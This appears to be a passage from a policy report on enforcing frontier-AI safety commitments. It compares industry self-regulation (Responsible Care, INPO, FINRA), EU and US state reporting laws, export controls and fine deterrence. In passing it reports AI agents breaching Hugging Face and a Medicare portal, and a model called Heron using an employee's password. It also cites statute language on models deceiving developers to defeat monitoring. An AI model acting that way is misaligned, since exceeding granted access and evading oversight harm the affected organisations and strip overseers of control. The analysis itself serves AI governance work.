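Infobae reported on 4 November that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, and no later action is known. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. But Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has said that companies should answer for harm from their chatbots, and that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting by themselves. On that view, a developer would find it harder to treat a break-in by its agents as an accident it was not responsible for.

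The FTC's interest could fade. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created, and Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "HOAX" in September. But the administration has since become stricter. In October, the Force responded to Anthropic models' use of government systems by telling the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. Neither Curi nor Infobae mentions a penalty for late reports.

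#### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general can continue enforcement even if the FTC stops. On 14 October, eight of them (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

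Most of the complaints concern ordinary users, but Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas wants the court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also seeks restrictions on developing self-improving models. If a judge granted these requests, the result would be close to a hold, imposed under a consumer law that wasn't written with AI in mind.

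The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said no system is perfect and the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Even if the states win, a judge may be reluctant to decide when a laboratory can resume its tests. A flag-and-review protocol could make a court order more practical by giving the judge an existing reviewer and a published standard.

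### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to join. Those members produced most of the American industry's output.

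Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for poor performance.

King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

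Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore found no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, but could not be confident that it slowed members' improvement.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this method left the answer uncertain because firms that joined might have differed from the others in ways the data didn't show, and few changed their membership during the study. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from the reasons for joining, they used pressures at a firm's other plants, which could affect its decision to join without changing pollution at the plant they were studying.

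They also found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6 per cent a year, so joining would have offset about a year of reductions.

The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however, because when they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, a reduction of about 15 per cent from the same baseline.

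An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. That difference may explain why members reduced explosions but not pollution. If so, an AI protocol without penalties would work better against accidents that hurt the developer than against those that hurt other companies, such as Hugging Face.

Mandatory certification by outsiders, which began in 2005, did not clearly improve the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. A certifier can confirm that a company has a safety procedure even if the procedure does little to prevent accidents.

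The programme may still have helped its members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. King and Lenox warned that membership could be a "smoke screen" that makes poor performers look like everyone else. An AI developer could similarly use the protocol's certificate to reassure customers unless reviewers check its work and publish failures.

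### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and gave it much more authority than the chemical companies had given their association. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, around 2011 INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, five to six weeks. If everyone worked throughout, that was 100 to 120 person-weeks, compared with three for a full review in Larkfield's industry.

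INPO then graded every plant in front of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant got a bad grade had to explain it to people who ran similar plants and could recognise a weak excuse. One industry official told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a member with the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Utilities therefore had good reason to act on INPO's private criticism before it reached the government.

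Insurance could add to the pressure because utilities have almost no choice of insurer. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the rating agency AM Best as saying that one mutual insurer covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States. A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it covers, so each shares the cost of the others' accidents. Accounts of INPO often say that a good INPO rating lowers a plant's premium. Firm evidence for the size of that effect is hard to find, so the example suggests a possible way to use insurance, not a proven one.

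The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been very successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His conclusion is plausible but hard to test by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at the same time. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

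The American Petroleum Institute was both the offshore drilling industry's expert body and its lobbyist, and these roles conflicted. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the institute regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would improve safety. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's own standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. Between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The planned AI standards body would face the same conflict if it also lobbied for its founders.

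### FINRA

Several recent AI proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines its member brokerage firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that leaves to avoid a penalty generally has to stop dealing with the public. A voluntary body cannot make membership compulsory on its own.

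The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. It approves most new FINRA rules and hears appeals against FINRA penalties, and firms can then appeal to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought that a private body should not expel the firm without government review, because expulsion would probably have closed the business.

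FINRA can impose large fines, but they might not deter an AI developer. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million, which was FINRA's largest penalty at the time but only about a ninth of the $625 million needed in the example. Exclusion from the market is a much stronger threat, especially for a firm that earns all its income there.

Compulsory membership does not prevent all misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records on advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, because hardly any comparable firms were outside it. It does show that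 a public disciplinary record has limited effect when other employers will overlook it.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, as part of a trade association | All nuclear utilities | Compulsory for almost all brokers dealing with the public | Voluntary |
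| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | Teams of specialists at every site | FINRA examiners | Some outside evaluators, with unequal access |
| Consequence | Gentle pressure | Bad grades and possible referral to the regulator | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Mostly bad publicity and possible lawsuits |
| Government support | Environmental law, but no required check of the codes | A regulator that can shut plants | A regulator that reviews FINRA's decisions | Consumer law and occasional intervention |
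| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong | Strong |

INPO and FINRA both combine regular inspection with a regulator that can threaten a company's business. Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand the work but don't belong to the industry association. Three industries are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways. But the weak result from chemical certification suggests that inspection without serious consequences may not be enough.

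AI developers meet one of INPO's conditions well, because only a few companies train the most powerful models and an accident at one can bring investigators to the others. METR's access to Anthropic is also a step towards serious inspection. But developers compete far more directly than nuclear utilities did, so they could not safely lend engineers to inspect one another's models. They also have no regulator that can routinely stop a dangerous training run.

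A voluntary protocol could borrow the practice of referral from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each member would authorise the reviewer in advance to report an unresolved breach to the FTC or a state attorney general, along with the promise the member had broken. The agency could still decline to act, but the member would have a reason to settle the matter first. Referral would work poorly for a breach that misled no consumer, and for a developer that had never joined.

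### How well AI companies have kept their promises

King and Lenox could check whether chemical companies kept their promises because the law required factories to report their emissions. AI developers produce no comparable public record of dangerous projects, so researchers have mostly scored what the companies disclose.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against the eight commitments first announced in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

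Wang and colleagues counted public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. A company can also score high by publishing an excellent policy that it ignores. The 2023 promises were vague, and because they covered only the most powerful models, some companies may have had fewer relevant duties than others. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, and it depends on how the scorers weight each promise.

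Later assessments were similarly mixed. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade in its safety index, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. A year later, the panel still thought that leading developers' frameworks had weak enforcement. The institute has campaigned for a pause on the most powerful systems, and its grades reflect a judgement about what companies ought to do as well as what they promised, so they are better evidence of weak safeguards than of broken commitments.

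Missed deadlines are easier to judge. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. It arrived in August, about three months late. It was less clear whether Google had broken its commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its safety document some weeks later. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. The two sides disagreed partly over whether making a model available as "experimental" counted as a release.

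Larkfield could prevent much of this uncertainty by defining "release", "internal use" and each deadline before it signs. An outside evaluator could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only whether Larkfield had kept its promises about security.

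## Enforcing the protocol by law

A law can impose duties on Norvane even if Norvane never joined the protocol, whereas an evaluator can check Larkfield only against promises Larkfield has made. The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to a government. The American statutes are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following the same template.

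### What developers must report, and when

| Rules | What the developer reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or will reach it | European Commission | Two weeks after reaching the threshold or learning that it will | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | A report on the model's risks, and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Before the model goes on the market; 2 to 15 days for incidents | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
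| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; every three months, or another reasonable schedule, for summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same, plus a statement of who owns and runs the company | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents; three months, or an agreed schedule, for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
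| Illinois's SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours for incidents; three months, or an agreed schedule, for summaries; 30 days to publish an audit | The same as New York |

In all three states, a developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

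#### Early notice in the European Union

The EU's notification requirement would apply to Heron before the model existed. Larkfield planned to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the EU threshold. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start when a developer learns that its model will meet the threshold. According to the Act's recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers know the total before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, also contains the two-week limit. Larkfield would therefore have to notify the Commission in January, at about the time it filed its first flag under the protocol.

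The European notice contains much less than that flag. Larkfield has to show that Heron meets the threshold, but it need not predict Heron's capabilities or describe any safeguards. It may argue in the notice that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size, and it doesn't have to wait for an answer before training. If Larkfield sends nothing, the Commission can classify Heron on its own initiative once it learns of the model.

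Developers that sign the Code of Practice have additional reporting duties. Before release, they must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, safeguards and outside evaluations, and they must update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The shortest deadlines for reporting an incident are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that after the first report, a signatory must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The updates would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where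 OpenAI learned the cause in stages.

The European Commission explains that the Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The rules might never apply to a model that Larkfield kept for its own researchers, however capable it was.

#### The narrow American definition of an incident

The three state laws require no notice before training. Their most urgent reports depend on a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

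- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

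Only the fourth event could cover the Hugging Face breach, which is not known to have injured anyone or caused more than $1 billion in damage, the laws' threshold for a catastrophe. A regulator would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just evaded its controls, and that the deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Heron's use of an employee's password in August would probably not qualify, because Heron deceived nobody at Larkfield. The Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face breach better, although an unreleased model did most of the damage.

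New York's deadline is stricter than California's in two ways. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline, which also starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't wait to finish investigating before it reports. Illinois adopted the same rule.

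#### Summaries of internal risk and the developer's own framework

The state laws come closest to a flag-and-review protocol in requiring summaries of risk from internal use, since these cover models that the public may never see. But a developer must send a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so a company that rarely assesses its internal models has little to send. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

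If Larkfield wrote the protocol into its published safety framework, as suggested earlier to protect employees, the hold would also become a legal duty in all three states. Larkfield could easily undo that duty, because a developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for it. It could drop the hold on Monday, open Heron to its engineers on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. The minimum clauses proposed earlier would prevent this by barring developers from applying a weaker rule to work already under review.

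The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Larkfield's framework contained the protocol and the company hid Egret while claiming to have flagged every training run, California could sue over that claim without bringing a consumer case.

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the general penalty clauses apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Larkfield had raised billions from investors but sold only $400 million of services, it would have to report incidents but could not be fined under these clauses for failing to do so.

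#### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* describes a version that barred companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required outside audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The amended law has none of these provisions. It does bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the requirement looks like a licence, Larkfield could meet it without mentioning what Heron can do.

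New York's office can also write new rules, including further reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. It might require reports of failed break-ins or more detail after an incident. A compulsory hold would probably need a new law, because the office's power to add requirements covers reporting and publication.

The annual audit in Illinois has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must understand frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Larkfield may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The ban on financial interests could be a problem for arrangements like Anthropic's with Accenture, since the two companies run a joint business group.

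The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything Larkfield publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably needed for the audit. Larkfield may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and may restrict notes and copies. The auditor's report covers whether Larkfield followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and how well its internal controls work. An auditor could find that Larkfield had fully followed a weak framework, and the law would not require the auditor to assess whether Heron was safe. Larkfield pays the auditor, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report, so officials may know less than the auditor does.

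California legislators also introduced two bills in 2025 that concern reviewers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' precautions, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither version would require developers to flag a project or wait for an answer. SB 813's legal defence would reward developers for accepting scrutiny, which may work well for those that expect to be sued. But certifiers might be lenient to win clients, so SB 813's certification scheme would work better with independence rules like those in AB 1405.

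### Enforcement so far

There are no publicly known fines under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or any of the three state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August.

Outsiders can infer little about compliance from the lack of fines, because all three states keep incident reports and internal-risk summaries out of public records. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. Until each state publishes its summary, the public can't tell how many reports, if any, its agency has received.

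The export controls that made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for two weeks in June 2026 were a much harsher intervention.

The Commerce Department's power to impose such controls comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department can require a licence from a single company without first publishing a general rule, and its decisions are exempt from most of the procedures companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

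Export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why Anthropic turned the models off for Americans as well. It is debatable how well these rules fit a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because a customer abroad receives the model's answers but not its weights.

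The suspension was fast and effective as a hold. But Anthropic had no published threshold to check beforehand, and officials had no deadline for deciding. Export controls also would not normally stop a developer's American staff from using a model at work, so they offer little protection against the dangers of internal deployment. They are better suited to rare emergencies than to routine review.

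### How large a fine has to be

Suppose Larkfield would gain G by hiding a project, and p is the chance that a regulator discovers it and wins the case. If Larkfield cares only about money, a fine, F, deters it only when:

F ≥ G / p

If Larkfield gains $50 million by breaking the protocol and has a 0.5 chance of being fined, the fine must reach $100 million to offset the gain. California's cap of $1 million is a hundredth of that. If Larkfield had a turnover of $40 billion, the EU's cap of 3 per cent of turnover would allow a fine of $1.2 billion, 12 times the necessary amount.

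The same formula gives the largest gain each maximum fine could deter. The right-hand column is based on the 16 per cent chance of discovery estimated earlier for a carefully hidden project, and on the assumption that every discovery leads to a fine.

| Maximum fine | Gain it deters if p = 0.5 | Gain it deters if p = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | $500,000 | $160,000 |
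| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $1.5 million | $480,000 |
| $30 million (New York's original bill) | $15 million | $4.8 million |
| $1.2 billion (3% of a $40 billion turnover in the EU) | $600 million | $192 million |

A prosecutor might count several violations. To reach $100 million, California would have to prove 100 violations, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 34. If Larkfield left Egret out of every quarterly summary, that might add four violations a year. New York's daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement comes to $365,000 a year. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about five minutes.

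The Illinois audit has a similar problem. The maximum fine for skipping it the first time is $1 million, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about cost might therefore skip the audit and pay the fine. Skipping it again in later years would be less attractive, because the maximum fine rises to $3 million.

A maximum fine based on a percentage of turnover works badly for a company with large investments and few sales. If Norvane had a turnover of $100 million, 3 per cent would be only $3 million. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is higher, but still far below the $100 million needed. Lawmakers could also tie the maximum to what the company spent on the hidden project. A secret training run that cost $200 million could then lead to a fine of that size, whatever the company's turnover.

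These are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose much less. Even a small fine can have some effect, because a company may also comply out of respect for the law or fear of bad publicity. But California's fine would do little to deter a company that has already decided to hide a project for money.

A power to stop the project reduces the fine that deterrence requires. If discovery costs Larkfield its whole gain as well as the fine, it keeps the gain only when nobody finds out. The condition becomes:

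F ≥ G × (1 − p) / p

With the same gain of $50 million and a 50 per cent chance of detection, a $50 million fine is now enough, half the previous amount. At a 16 per cent chance, the required fine also falls by $50 million, from $312.5 million to $262.5 million, but that is a cut of only 16 per cent. The power to stop the work therefore reduces the required fine by the largest proportion where regulators already have a good chance of detecting a violation. It also depends on stopping the work before the company benefits. If Egret has already produced a better design for the next model, shutting it down won't erase what Larkfield's engineers have learned.

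### Bills, pre-emption and Australia's plan

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it places no duties on developers. Congress could remove the duties that states impose on them by pre-empting, or overriding, state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Supporters of pre-emption can reasonably argue that one national rule would be simpler than 50, and that a dangerous model is equally dangerous in every state. The effect of pre-emption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A national duty to flag could improve on all three, since none requires notice before training, but pre-emption without a replacement would leave only developers' voluntary promises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to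 challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

The three states already have a gentler way to avoid duplication. They can recognise a federal standard at least as strict as their own and let developers comply with that instead. In Illinois, the standard would have to cover incident reports, measures against catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The voluntary federal review that Trump ordered in June would not qualify, because it doesn't require developers to do any of this.

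Australia may go further than the American states. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers and propose a new regulator, in response to the OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties. Developers would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
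- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes.

The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical help. The reportable incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. That phrase could cover Heron's use of the password, but the American definition probably would not. According to the same report, it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review, including one to consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

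The plan does not specify which companies it covers, how quickly they must report, how large the penalties are or when the law starts. The announcement also included no power to hold back a model until an evaluation ends. Developers would have to "allow" an evaluation, but could perhaps keep using the model during it.

The review also recommended that the government explore "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use a company's own incident report against it. Without them, Larkfield's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible. If they are too broad, Larkfield could escape punishment for any violation by reporting it. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of a prompt report but let the regulator act on evidence it finds elsewhere. It would not protect a company that reported only after someone else had discovered the incident.

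### Three legal designs

A legislature making the protocol compulsory could choose how much power to give officials over a flagged project. The options differ most in what happens to the project if officials do nothing.

| Design | What Larkfield does in January | If officials do nothing | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Files and starts training at once | Training continues | The EU's two-week notice |
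| Notice with power to stop | Files and waits 30 days | Training starts on day 31 | American trials of new drugs on people |
| Prior approval | Applies and waits for permission | Training never starts | American approval of new drugs for sale |

The US Food and Drug Administration uses both of the stricter designs. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing an application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The company needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. An AI law could likewise set different rules for training, internal use and release.

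#### The case for each

A notice-only rule costs little money and does the least damage if officials are slow or mistaken. It also gives a government the facts it needs to write stricter rules. Legislators find it easy to accept. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Illinois Senate and 110–0 in the House, though that bill's audits go beyond notice. But if officials read Larkfield's filing and conclude that Heron is dangerous, they have no legal way to stop it. They would have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

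Giving officials the power to stop projects addresses this while letting most projects continue, because officials intervene only in the cases that worry them. The EU has a partial version for models already on the market. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. Extending these powers to training and internal use would let officials act before the damage occurs. But if the agency has too few staff, every project will start after 30 days, whether or not anyone has read its filing.

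Prior approval removes that danger by making the developer wait. It also puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, since Larkfield knows far more about Heron than any official does. The case for it is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) lists pre-deployment licences as a possible enforcement tool. It also proposes that if a model might reach the highest risk level before its next tests, development should stop until the developer has applied adequate safeguards.

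Prior approval requires a developer to show that its model is safe, but no test can yet settle that question. An agency might therefore refuse every application, or approve any that came with enough paperwork. Harmless projects would also wait along with dangerous ones if the agency lost its director or its budget.

#### Speed

If an agency took 90 days to review each of Heron's four flags, as the American biology policy allows, some part of the Heron project would be on hold for 360 days, or 120 days if each review took 30. Even 30 days is too slow in an emergency. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after its staff discovered the compromised server, so a regulator would have needed power to act within hours. The law could let one official stop the flagged step for 72 hours on limited evidence, since a stop that short does little damage if the official is wrong. A panel would then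 have to confirm or lift the order.

#### Expertise

Ayobami concedes that developers are currently better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models, and suggests borrowing a solution from banking. After the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began writing the economic scenarios for banks' stress tests, while the banks used their own models to predict their losses. Similarly, a regulator could choose the 40 software flaws and the time limit for Heron's hacking test, Larkfield could run it, and a government-accredited auditor could repeat a sample. The regulator would need enough experts to choose good tests, but not to run them all. Larkfield could still train Heron to fail the test, so the flaws would have to stay secret and change often.

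#### Capture

A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, particularly if its staff hope to work for them later. The temptation is strongest under prior approval, because a licence is valuable and large developers benefit when smaller ones can't get one. An office that only receives notices has less power to favour a company. New York and Illinois will fund their offices by charging large developers. These fees are safer than an industry body's voluntary fees because Larkfield can't stop paying by resigning, but the office still depends on the industry for its income.

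Publishing decisions would help outsiders notice favouritism. If the regulator held Norvane's model for 60 days and cleared a similar one from Larkfield in 10, it should have to explain the difference, leaving out confidential details. Banning staff from joining a company soon after reviewing its models would also help prevent favouritism, but it would make scarce experts harder to recruit.

#### Developers abroad

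The laws already reach some foreign companies. The EU covers anyone who places a model on its market, and New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Some critics argue that strict domestic rules would move dangerous work to other countries, but a developer abroad that wants customers in these markets still has a reason to comply, especially if the regulator can block its sales. A fine alone has less effect on a company with no office or bank account within the regulator's reach.

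The objection is stronger against prior approval than against notice, which takes a domestic developer almost no time. It applies most strongly to open models. A foreign developer with no business in Europe or the United States could train a model as capable as Heron and publish its weights, and Europeans and Americans could download it the same day. Their laws could not make the developer wait before publishing, though they could require local companies to check the model before using it.
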